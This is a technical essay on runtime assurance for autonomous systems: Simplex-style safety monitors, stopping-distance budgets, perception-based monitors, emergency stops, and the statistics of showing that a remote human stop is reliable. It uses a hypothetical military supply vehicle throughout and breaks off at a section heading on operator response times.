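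This works because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Suppose a company has a fast but unverified program for sorting lists of names. A short second program can check whether the output contains the same names as the input, in alphabetical order. If it doesn't, a slow but verified program sorts the input again. The company gets a correct list every time, however unreliable the fast program is.

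### The Simplex architecture

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace this design to 1998, when Seto and colleagues proposed it for control systems under the name "Simplex architecture". In the supply vehicle, the driving software and its network would be the advanced controller, which nobody has proved safe. A fallback controller would do nothing except brake in a straight line. A monitor and a switch would sit between these two controllers and the vehicle's motor and brakes. Perhaps ten times a second, the following would happen:

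1. The driving software proposes an action, such as continuing at 8 m/s.
2. The monitor measures the vehicle's speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle.
3. It calculates where the vehicle could be by the time a later switch to the fallback would take effect.
4. If the fallback could still stop the vehicle safely from all of those positions, the switch lets the proposed action through.
5. If not, the switch disconnects the driving software and the fallback brakes.

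Engineers call the wider family of such designs runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the advanced controller can be a neural network, ordinary software or a human pilot, because the protection doesn't depend on how that controller works. Engineers therefore don't have to verify the monitor again each time they retrain the network. They still need some confidence in the network, because the vehicle is useless if the monitor has to brake every few metres.

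### When to switch

A monitor that waited for a safety limit to be broken would act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to identify which states are recoverable, meaning that the fallback can keep the system safe from that point on.

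Let x be the current state and R the set of recoverable states. Let τ be the time until the next check, plus the time a switch needs to take effect. Reach(x, τ) is the set of all states the system could enter during that time with the advanced controller in charge. The advanced controller may stay in charge only while

Reach(x, τ) ⊆ R

The monitor may leave the advanced controller in charge only while every state reachable during the delay is in R, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. If a check finds even one reachable state outside R, the monitor switches to the fallback immediately. This is still in time, because the previous check covered the whole period until the switch takes effect.

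For a vehicle travelling at speed v towards an obstacle d metres away, with brakes that slow it at a, the recoverable states are those in which d is at least v²/2a. The condition becomes

d − vτ ≥ v²/2a

This assumes that the vehicle can't speed up during the delay. If it can, the calculation has to use the higher speed.

Few systems have such a simple formula. Engineers can calculate R beforehand, or the monitor can simulate the fallback at every check. Hobbs and colleagues note that the first approach becomes intractable for complex systems and tends to classify many safe states as unsafe. Simulation works better in a changing environment, but its predictions may become less accurate as the recovery gets longer. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common shortcut of shrinking R by the furthest the state can move in one time step. If the supply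 vehicle's monitor checks every 0.1 s, that margin is 0.8 m. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), rules that check only one step ahead take very little computing time, but they become overly cautious when the region they rely on is too small.

The designers also have to decide when the driving software gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the condition holds again, the vehicle may brake, creep forward and brake again. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) sets a minimum time for the fallback to stay in control, long enough for the system to settle. The designers could instead keep the vehicle stopped until a person releases it, which seems better for the supply vehicle because someone may be standing too close to the bumper for any sensor to detect.

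### The vehicle's time budget

The stopping distance is the speed v times the total delay, plus v²/2a, where a is the deceleration. At 8 m/s and 4 m/s², braking takes 2 s and covers 8 m. The operator's delay is his response time plus 0.7 s for the radio and brakes. Suppose the onboard monitor, which needs no radio, takes 0.2 s from measurement to braking.

| What triggers the braking | Total delay | Distance covered during the delay | Stopping distance |
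|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard monitor | 0.2 s | 1.6 m | 9.6 m |
| Operator who responds in 1.5 s | 2.2 s | 17.6 m | 25.6 m |
| Operator who responds in 5 s | 5.7 s | 45.6 m | 53.6 m |

If a person first becomes visible at 40 m, braking must begin within 32 m, which the vehicle covers in 4 s. Subtracting the 0.7 s leaves the operator at most 3.3 s to notice the person, decide and press the button. An operator who takes 1.5 s stops the vehicle with 14.4 m to spare. One who takes 5 s presses the button just as the vehicle reaches the person at full speed. Only experiments can show how long real operators take, but the developer can lower the speed limit. At 6 m/s, even the operator who takes 5 s would stop the vehicle within 38.7 m.

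All these figures assume that the person stands still. If he walks towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s, the operator's limit falls from 3.3 s to just under 2.4 s. He might also walk into the road from the side, and he can cover 3.3 m in the 2.2 s the vehicle needs to stop after the monitor's measurement. To guarantee that the vehicle never hits a walking person, the monitor would have to treat anyone within 3.3 m of the vehicle's path as if they were already in it, and on a busy base the vehicle might then hardly move.

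Designers often avoid this by assuming that others behave predictably. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), which tests Simplex on autonomous vehicles, assumes that an opposing vehicle keeps its speed and direction for a short time. This assumption makes the autonomous vehicle usable, but the guarantee no longer covers an opposing vehicle that suddenly turns round.

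The aviation standard that Nagarajan and colleagues describe has a rule that helps find gaps in the budget. Every operating point must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, the developer must build one or forbid operation there. At 8 m/s, the operator who responds in 1.5 s can stop the vehicle in time only where people become visible at least 25.6 m away. The monitor can do so where they appear at least 9.6 m away. If a mechanic could step out from behind a parked truck 5 m ahead, neither is fast enough at that speed, and the vehicle must pass the truck at no more than about 5.5 m/s for the monitor to be enough.

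### What a proof covers and what it assumes

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove safety for a version of the Simplex architecture in which nobody has verified the advanced controller or the fallback controller. The monitor always stores a complete plan that ends in something the system can safely do forever, such as staying parked. At each step, the fallback controller proposes a new plan that starts with the advanced controller's next command. The monitor accepts the new plan only if it can show the plan is safe, and otherwise continues with the stored one.

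The system always has a safe plan because it starts with one and, at every step, either follows the rest of that plan or replaces it with another safe one. This proof holds whatever the two controllers output. In one case study, the controllers were imperfect neural networks steering 15 F-16s across a circle. They caused a collision when used directly, but with the monitor the aircraft stayed 1,500 feet apart.

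The theorem assumes that the monitor never accepts an unsafe plan. It does not guarantee that the system is useful, because a monitor that rejects every plan also meets this condition, even though its vehicle could never set off. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove separately that the advanced controller keeps control if its commands are always recoverable and the other two parts work as well as possible.

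The monitor needs an accurate physical model to judge whether a plan is safe. Suppose the supply vehicle's monitor assumes braking at 4 m/s², but mud on the road reduces this to 2 m/s², so the vehicle now needs 17.6 m to stop. A monitor that waits until a person is 9.6 m away will brake exactly as its engineers proved it would, and the vehicle will hit the person at about 5.7 m/s. The developer could base the calculation on the worst surface in the operating domain, but the vehicle would then brake earlier and more often.

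The proof also needs an upper limit on the delay, not an average. If the monitor usually takes 0.2 s but takes 0.5 s when its processor is busy, the vehicle travels another 2.4 m. The plan must end in a state that is actually safe. "Stop and stay there" meets the mathematical definition only if the model includes everything that could happen to a stationary vehicle. A model containing only speed and distance omits the possibility that a train hits a vehicle stopped on the tracks.

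Software faults can also defeat the monitor. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller, and guarantees safety only if the monitor and the fallback run correctly. If all three share a computer and the advanced controller crashes it, the vehicle loses its protection at the same moment. Running the monitor on separate hardware removes that particular risk.

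Nagarajan and colleagues report that the monitor, switch and fallback must meet the same assurance level the advanced function would have needed. If missing a person on the road counts as Level B, the monitor has to be Level B. The draft aviation standard for machine learning stops at Level C, so it wouldn't let a developer use a neural network for that monitor. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the published version of the runtime assurance standard that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, allows for a person to serve as the recovery function. Developers can follow DO-178C to build Level B software, but there is no equivalent process for operators, so the assurance case needs direct evidence about the person in that role.

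### Monitors that rely on learned perception

The sorting example worked because a simple program can check whether a list is in order. To check whether the road ahead is clear, the supply vehicle's monitor has to solve much of the problem the network failed to solve. If the monitor takes its distances from the network, and the network has missed the mechanic, it calculates as if the road were empty and lets the vehicle continue. Every step of the proof is still valid, but it starts from a false sensor reading.

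*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) describes the general difficulty that safety rules concern distances, speeds and clearances, which a camera-based monitor must infer from images alone.

The most convincing solution is a monitor that does not need to recognise objects. A laser scanner can measure the distance to whatever reflects its beam, so the monitor could brake for anything in the path taller than 20 cm. Engineers can test and analyse such a rule with ordinary methods. The vehicle would also brake for tall grass and perhaps for steam, and it would miss a mechanic lying flat. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that guards that intervene too readily can make the wider system unsafe, so the developer would have to study the needless stops too.

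Researchers have also tried to bound the errors of learned perception. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) calculates a camera's position with a formal guarantee, but only when the camera is looking at a target of known shape. The supply vehicle could use this method to line up with a marked loading bay. The method wouldn't help the mechanic, because people have no fixed shape.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) studied simulated cruise control in different weather and road conditions. They collected data on how far the learned perception could be wrong. During each simulated drive, their software used these data to work out which true situations might lie behind each reading, and acted on the riskiest. For example, if a reading of 30 m has sometimes meant a true distance of 22 m, the car brakes as though the distance were 22 m.

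Miao and colleagues tried the method on 45 scenarios in which the uncorrected system had become unsafe, and it kept the car safe in 33 of them. Journeys in the corrected scenarios took only 2.8% longer on average, so the car wasn't just stopping all the time. This is a good result, and it measures performance when the perception system fails, as the supply vehicle's case must. But the method failed in 12 of the 45 scenarios, whereas the supply vehicle's backup can be allowed to fail for only one in every 100 people the network misses. Miao and colleagues think the remaining failures may have occurred where the data hadn't captured the true range of errors. The method would also be hard to use when the network misses a person completely. An "empty road" reading has sometimes meant a person in the road, so a vehicle that always acted on the riskiest possibility would never move.

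Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) make the guarantee probabilistic in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. Their perception component, tested on aircraft taxiing, outputs a set of possible positions instead of one. They adjust the size of the sets on calibration images until each contains the true position with a chosen probability, such as 99%. The monitor, which they call a shield, permits an action only if it would be safe for every position in the set.

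The 99% holds only if images in service come from the same distribution as the calibration images, and it is an average, so most of the failures could occur at dusk. Even with perfect perception, the long-term guarantee can be very weak. Scarbro and colleagues prove that if each permitted action carries a risk of at most λ, the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ at one in 10,000 and ten steps a second, the proof guarantees only that the risk over an hour is at most 97%, though the true risk may be far lower.

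Their shield can also reach a state in which it permits no action. They suggest that a system might then abort or return to manual control. Returning to manual control is worrying for an override case, because the person takes over just when the software has no action left that it can show to be safe.

A monitor might instead check how confident the network is. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a guard that makes small changes to the most influential parts of an image and measures how often the network's answer stays the same. If the answer is unstable, the vehicle has a reason to slow down. But they warn that the guard isn't suitable for detecting unfamiliar surroundings, where the network may be consistently wrong. For example, the check would pass if the network repeatedly reported no person where the mechanic is kneeling.

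### Emergency stops and other fallbacks

Once something has triggered a stop, the machine still has to stop in the right way. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes two kinds of emergency stop. In a category 0 stop, the machine cuts power to its moving parts immediately. In a category 1 stop, it keeps the power on to stop under control and then cuts it. (Category 2, a controlled stop that leaves the power on, is for ordinary use and not for emergencies.)

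A category 0 stop relies on few components, so it still works when the control software has failed. But if the supply vehicle's brakes needed power, cutting the power would leave it coasting. Designers can fit brakes that springs apply when the power is cut, but if those brakes come on all at once, the wheels may lock and a loaded truck may slide. A category 1 stop could brake firmly in a straight line, provided the brake controller still worked. The developer can combine the two types of stop by starting a controlled stop and having a separate timer cut the power after, say, 3 s.

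A related standard, ISO 13850, requires an emergency stop to take priority over all other functions without impairing other protective measures. Resetting the button must not restart the machine. The standard also prohibits using an emergency stop as a substitute for proper safeguards, which suggests that a remote stop button should not be used to make up for a poor network. However, these standards cover machinery, and most machines can stay where they stop.

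A vehicle in traffic usually can't stop safely where it is. Mehmood and colleagues suggest steering an autonomous car to the side of the road before stopping it. The supply vehicle's simple fallback can't steer, so it would suit a closed base better than a public road. Bloomfield and colleagues list gentler recovery actions, including briefly correcting the course or continuing at reduced speed, but each extra action adds software that the developer must verify.

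For aircraft, the fallback depends on how they fly. A drone with rotors can head for the closest emergency landing site. For fixed-wing aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues propose flying in circles that don't cross, to give people time to intervene. Circling is safe only while the fuel lasts, so the assurance case needs a claim about what happens when it runs out. Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a cargo aircraft, meant for unpopulated areas, that ends its own flight if it leaves its permitted zone. This fallback is reasonable only where the ground below is unpopulated.

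A weapon in flight, such as an artillery shell, may have no fallback. A guided missile might be able to turn away or destroy itself if its designers provided for that, but only until some point before impact. Suppose a missile flying towards a building at 250 m/s can accelerate sideways at 50 m/s² and must land at least 200 m away. It needs about 2.8 s, or 700 m of flight, to move that far sideways. A veto that arrives 2 s before impact is too late, even if the operator is right and the radio works. There must also be somewhere else for the missile to land, or for its debris to fall if it destroys itself. A munition that can circle gives the operator more time, until its battery runs low.

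### Who has priority

A person and a monitor can give conflicting commands, and the designers must decide beforehand which prevails. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 gives priority to the pilot. Its monitor predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, and if that path comes too close to the ground, the aircraft rolls level and pulls up. In 2016 the system saved a student pilot who had passed out.

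Hobbs and colleagues report that the collision-avoidance system's requirements had a strict order: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose a lower level of protection or switch the system off. The system must not activate during a landing or refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The order of the requirements was critical to pilots' acceptance. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

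Giving the pilot priority works well when the danger is that the pilot does nothing, since an unconscious pilot won't override the recovery. The risk is that a conscious but spatially disoriented pilot interrupts a correct recovery and flies into the ground.

If the monitor has priority, a confused or careless person can't override it, but nobody can correct its mistakes. Suppose the supply vehicle comes under fire and its monitor classifies drifting smoke as an obstacle. The operator can see that the road is clear and presses "proceed", but the vehicle stays where it is.

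On the base, the safest arrangement is probably to let either the operator or the monitor stop the vehicle and to require clearance from both before it moves. This causes more needless stops, and it still needs an exception wherever standing still is dangerous. If the operator presses stop on a level crossing, the vehicle should perhaps clear the rails before it brakes. But any software that can delay a stop command can also fail and block one, so the developer should limit the delay to a few seconds and enforce that limit outside the driving software. On a route under fire, the army may want the operator to be able to overrule the monitor. The safety case then has to treat that override as a separate hazard, with evidence about who can use it and how often they use it wrongly.

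Monitors can also conflict with each other. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area. One experimental system deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it may cross the boundary while avoiding the ground. A single monitor that considered both dangers might find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would cost more to develop.

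Even when a design gives the operator priority, timing can take it away. Designers tend to make a monitor act as late as possible to avoid needless interventions. In tests during the 1990s, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The Auto GCAS designers used these tests to decide that a recovery wouldn't count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 s before the last possible moment.

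If the supply vehicle's monitor waits in the same way, it brakes when a person is 9.6 m away. An operator who sees that it hasn't braked can't make up for the failure, because even if he reacts instantly, his command needs 13.6 m to stop the vehicle. He would have to press stop much earlier, before he could know whether the monitor would work. The instruction to stop the vehicle whenever it isn't visibly slowing for someone therefore makes sense only if the vehicle normally slows early. If the driving software always begins to slow by 35 m, an operator who sees no change at that point still has about 2.7 s to act.

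## Testing and statistics: how reliable an override can be shown to be

The stopping calculations give the operator a deadline, but they don't show how often he will meet it or how often the radio and brakes will work. Engineers find that out by running trials and counting failures. The developer of the supply vehicle wants to show that the remote stop works for at least 99 of every 100 people the network misses, and must first work out how many trials that would take.

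### Counting successes

Suppose the stop succeeds with probability R each time, and no trial affects another. The probability that n trials in a row all succeed is then Rⁿ. A less reliable stop would have an even smaller chance of a perfect run. If the developer makes n large enough to bring Rⁿ down to 5%, a stop that falls short of R will pass at most one time in 20. Statisticians then say that a perfect run supports the claim with 95% confidence. For any confidence C, the developer sets Rⁿ = 1 − C and takes logarithms:

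n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R)

| Reliability claimed, at 95% confidence | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

If no test fails, the number of tests needed for 95% confidence is about three divided by the failure rate that the developer wants to rule out. A single failure raises that number by almost 60%. The developer has to fix the number before testing starts, because testing until the results look good enough would overstate the confidence.

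The supply vehicle therefore needs 299 trials without a failure, all in situations where the network has missed someone. If the network misses one person in 1,000, the vehicle has to meet about 299,000 people, on average, to produce that many trials. At 50 people a day, that takes 16 years. Testing the whole vehicle directly against its limit of one failure in 100,000 would take 299,572 encounters, almost the same number. Testing the network and the operator separately therefore reduces the work only if engineers can find the network's misses with less effort than by driving around. Replaying recorded misses to operators would take less effort, but the developer then has to argue that these scenes resemble the ones the operators will face.

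### When the trials don't match the real use

According to *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012), random testing is statistically valid only if each kind of test case is exactly as likely as in real operation and testers can reliably tell success from failure. The formula also requires that the trials be independent and that the system stay the same.

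Trials of people are rarely independent. Suppose ten operators do 30 trials each, and a tenth of the variation in the results comes from differences between operators. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the 300 trials by 1 + 29 × 0.1, or 3.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 77 independent trials. If every trial succeeds, the results support a reliability of 0.96, not the 0.99 that 300 independent trials would support. The problem is worse in trials of the network. A thousand consecutive video frames of one kneeling mechanic are closer to one trial than to a thousand, because a network that misses him in one frame will probably miss him in the next.

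The mix of conditions affects the operators' results as well as the network's. If operators stop the vehicle for 99.5% of people by day and 90% at night, and 5% of the trials take place at night, the overall rate is just over 99%. If the army then moves a fifth of its deliveries to the night, the rate drops to 97.6%, although no operator has got worse. An enemy makes this much harder to correct for, because he can choose the conditions. If the stop fails only behind the fuel store, where the radio is weak, accidents will seldom happen there, but an attacker can wait for the vehicle to reach that spot. Random trials don't measure this risk, so the developer needs separate evidence about how easily an attacker could find or create the conditions in which the stop fails.

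Each time the network is retrained, the count of operator trials must restart from zero, though the count for the radio and brakes usually carries over. Operators also change, even when the network does not. Someone who stopped the vehicle for every dummy in his first week may do worse after six uneventful months.

### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

Aircraft requirements are far stricter than the supply vehicle's. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years, and a single failure would still give a very poor estimate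 of the failure rate.

Developers have tried to shorten the wait by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

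Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking how well past success predicts future success. Suppose an observer initially treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then sees n successes in a row. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the next n trials also succeed is (n + 1)/(2n + 1). For 299 trials, this is almost exactly one half. To expect better odds, the observer would need other grounds, such as knowledge of the design. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

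Modest reliability would be enough for much of the supply vehicle. If engineers can test the radio and brakes once every two minutes, 2,995 stops take about 100 hours. Littlewood and Rushby think random testing can give strong evidence down to a failure probability of about one in 10,000. That would take 29,956 stops, or six weeks of testing day and night. Engineers cannot test operators at this pace, because a person who sees an emergency every two minutes is not doing an operator's normal job.

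### Conservative Bayesian inference

The formula leaves out what the engineers know about the design. Bayesian methods can include this knowledge, because they start from a distribution of someone's beliefs about the failure rate and update it with the test results. But an assessor can rarely justify a complete distribution, and a convenient choice may be too optimistic. Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this problem. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), the method supports only the most pessimistic claim that the evidence allows.

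The assessor states just the beliefs she can defend. Suppose she has studied the halt mechanism's design and is 90% sure that it fails no more than once in 10,000 commands. She wants to be 95% sure, after testing, that it fails no more than once in 1,000. Of all the distributions that fit her belief, the least favourable puts 90% of the probability at exactly one in 10,000 and the remaining 10% just above one in 1,000. After n successes, her confidence in the claim is at least

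0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after 830 successes, compared with 2,995 by the zero-failure formula. If she is only 50% sure at the start, she needs 3,270, more than the formula requires. The saving comes entirely from her earlier confidence, which the safety case has to support with separate evidence, such as reviews that trace each line of code to a requirement. An assessor has much weaker grounds for being 90% sure of anything about a new network or a new group of operators.

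In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) applied these methods to nuclear plants and autonomous vehicles, allowing for dependence between trials. They found that an assessor who begins with too little confidence will eventually lose confidence as successes accumulate. In some scenarios, a perfect record gives less confidence than a record with a few failures. A possible explanation is that an unbroken run of successes may mean either that the system is good or that the tests keep repeating one another, while a few failures would suggest that the tests vary.

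Conservative methods can also help an army decide how fast to expand a deployment. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the worst-case probability that software will run without failure over a stated number of future uses. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a related scheme, confidence bootstrapping, in which the owner starts with a small deployment, so that little can go wrong, and expands it as failure-free operation raises the lower limit on future safety. In the supply vehicle example, the army might run one vehicle in daylight for a month, then three.

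The same paper describes methods for reusing evidence gathered before a software change, provided the developer can argue that the change made the system no worse. That argument has to cover the network and the operator together, because a better network can leave the operator with misses that are harder to catch, as in the earlier example of an update.

### A precedent from missile ranges

Missiles and drones on American test ranges often carry a flight termination system, which destroys them or brings them down if they head somewhere dangerous. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) requires these systems to have a reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence.

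By the formula, a project would have to terminate 2,995 flights in a row to demonstrate a reliability of 0.999, which would take far more missiles than it has. The standard instead requires a "statistically predicted" reliability, and treats the requirement as met if the project complies with the rest of the document by following the design rules, testing the components thoroughly, and testing the complete system before flight. The 0.999 figure is therefore a prediction from parts and design, with much less direct evidence behind it than its precision suggests. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) used the same figure for launches and required an analysis that also accounted for storage, transport, handling and maintenance. Newer launch rules have separate categories for highly reliable and reduced-reliability flight safety systems (Federal Register, 2025).

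Under the design rules, no single failure may stop the termination system from working, except in a few parts such as antennas. The duplicated halves have separate power sources, and designers mount them as far apart as they can so that one explosion or loose bracket doesn't disable both. A failure elsewhere in the vehicle must not disable the termination system either. If a remotely piloted drone has no autopilot, losing its control link must make it unable to glide, so that it falls inside an area the range has already cleared of people. Nobody can cancel a termination after it has been triggered.

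The developer of the supply vehicle could copy most of this for the equipment between the stop button and the brakes. The override claim allows one failure in 100, or ten in 1,000. If that equipment met the 0.999 requirement, it would account for one of those ten, leaving about nine for the display and the operator.

The 0.999 requirement covers only the termination system. Somebody on the ground still has to watch the tracking data and decide to send the command, and the figure doesn't include the chance that this person is slow or wrong. The ranges reduce that risk by having their own safety staff operate the consoles during a flight, and the project that owns the missile can't trigger a termination without their approval. The safety staff therefore have less reason to hesitate over an expensive missile than its owner would, whereas an operator whose supervisor complains about late deliveries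 lacks this independence.

### A complex channel and a simple one

A developer can multiply the failure rates of a network and its backup to get the rate at which both fail together only if the failures are independent. If the network misses one person in 1,000 and the backup fails one time in 1,000, independent failures would coincide one time in a million. But suppose 1% of situations are difficult, and each fails in 10% of the difficult ones and never in the others. Each still fails once in 1,000 overall, but both fail together in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all situations, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate for independent failures.

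Littlewood and Rushby found an exception while working on a problem from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its main shutdown system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim they were free of mistakes. The required failure probability was one in 1,000 demands. A second shutdown system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might believe that its design contains no mistakes. Either system can shut down the reactor by itself.

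Let pA be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand. Let pB be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which its design would fail. If B is perfect, the whole system never fails, so a system failure requires both that A fails on this demand and that B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does. Whether B contains a fault is a permanent fact about its design and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Once pA and pB are known, A's failure on a difficult demand therefore gives no information about whether B has a fault. The two probabilities can then be multiplied:

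P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

With pA at one in 1,000 and pB at one in 100, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands.

The result requires the system to have a guaranteed safe state, as *Developing Confidence in Certain Architectures Through Practical Statistical Reasoning* points out, and either channel must be able to bring the system to it. The channels must also share very little. "Perfect" has to mean that the channel meets the real safety requirement, because a program may match its specification exactly while the specification is wrong. If a test reveals a fault in B, the claim of perfection no longer holds and the engineers have to replace the channel.

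An assessor's doubts about the two channels may also be connected. If A fails because its designers misunderstood the requirements, she may reasonably worry that B's designers did too. Littlewood and Rushby account for this by adding C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, so that the bound becomes approximately C + pA × pB. They suggest one in 100,000 for C, which would double the result in the example. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues return to this difficulty in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, where they consider a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

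The supply vehicle's operator can't serve as channel B, because any person will eventually miss something. The laser monitor described earlier is a better candidate, although the developer could claim perfection only for people who are upright or kneeling, and would need another argument for anyone lying in the road. The monitor and the driving software also share the same brakes, so a brake fault belongs in C. If the developer accepts the suggested value for C, it uses up the vehicle's entire allowance of one failure in 100,000, leaving none for the two channels.

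pB is a degree of belief, and *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes estimating it from experience with earlier, similar systems. Researchers disagree about how far to trust such numbers in a safety argument. A pB of one in 100 means a 99% chance that every monitor in the fleet has a sound design and a 1% chance that they all share a fault. It doesn't mean that the monitor fails on one trip in 100. If the monitors do share a fault, the vehicles might be no safer than if they had no monitor.

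### The weakest link and the credit for an operator

The remote stop can't be more reliable than the weakest of its seven links. If the operator notices 90% of the people the network misses, and everything after that works 99.9% of the time, the stop succeeds 89.9% of the time. Making the radio and brakes a hundred times more reliable would raise that only to just under 90%. A developer with a limited budget gains far more from testing and improving what the operator sees and does, although the brakes are easier to test.

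The oil, gas and chemical industries have long had to decide how much to rely on a person who responds to an alarm. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, assumes that an operator in a well-designed system typically fails to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, it thinks a failure rate of one in 100 may be achievable, but no better. Anyone who claims more than a tenfold reduction in risk has to treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety system. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* uses the same threshold, as does EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, in its definition of a *Safety Related Alarm*.

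Engineers often attribute the tenfold limit to IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants. In the edition published by IEC (2003), clause 9.4.2 limits the plant's ordinary control system to a risk reduction below ten, unless that system meets the requirements of a functional safety standard. The clause doesn't mention operators, but the limit applies to them in practice because their alarms usually arrive through the ordinary control system. In the current edition, the limit is in clause 9.3, which Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* discusses.

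For the supply vehicle, a tenfold credit reduces one missed person in 1,000 to one failure in 10,000, which is still ten times the limit. Even this credit looks generous, because the vehicle's operator has at most 3.3 seconds to respond and gets no alarm when the network misses someone, whereas a plant operator has an alarm and often several minutes.

The developer could try to improve the network until it misses no more than one person in 10,000, and would then need 29,956 encounters without a miss to show it. A second safeguard that cut the risk by another factor of ten would also close the gap, but it would need its own sensor. In its guidance on applying the standard, IEC (2003) explains that even the lowest safety level is difficult to reach in practice when the ordinary control system and the safety system share a sensor. The network and the supply vehicle's operator use the same cameras.

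If the developer instead claims HSE's best figure, the operator fails for one in 100 of the people the network misses. That leaves none of the allowance for failures of the radio or the brakes. The developer would also need at least 299 unannounced trials without a failure, using operators who have done the job long enough to be bored by it.

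## Experiments with human operators: whether people notice, decide and act in time

The supply vehicle's operator has at most 3.3 seconds to notice a person, decide to stop and press the button, and must do this in time for 99 of every 100 people the network misses. According to HSE's figures for plant operators, that success rate is at the limit of what people can achieve, even with an alarm. Experiments on drivers, remote operators and people using automated advice suggest that the vehicle's operator would succeed far less often.

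### Taking over from an automated car

Most research on response times concerns cars that drive themselves but sometimes need the driver to take over. In a typical experiment, someone sits in a driving simulator and reads or uses a phone while the car drives. The car then sounds a warning, perhaps because two crashed vehicles block the lane, and a computer measures how long the person takes to brake, steer or press a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean takeover time across all experimental conditions was 2.72 s.

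Mean times for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s, largely because the drivers had different tasks. People who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 s. People who saw a 60-second countdown took almost 20 s, presumably because they had no reason to hurry. In urgent situations, mostly with a collision no more than 8 s away, the average was 2.25 s. Where drivers had been holding a phone or tablet, the average was 3.61 s.

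Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence about causes. Holding a device slowed drivers by 1.33 s on average. Drivers taking over for the second time were 1.00 s faster than on their first attempt. Trials that give each operator many emergencies in one afternoon therefore probably underestimate how long operators would take in real use, because an operator who hasn't needed to stop the vehicle for months is more like a driver taking over for the first time.

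Response times also vary between people, and conditions with slower averages tended to have a wider spread. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers either to monitor the car or to read a newspaper. The newspaper readers responded more slowly and varied more. Individual times ranged from 1.9 s to 25.7 s, though the drivers were under no time pressure, so the slowest probably weren't trying to be quick. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton advised designers to accommodate the full range of response times, not only the mean or median. The range matters even more for an assurance case, because a group of operators can average 2.25 s and still include many who take longer than 3.3 s.

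### How many would respond within 3.3 seconds

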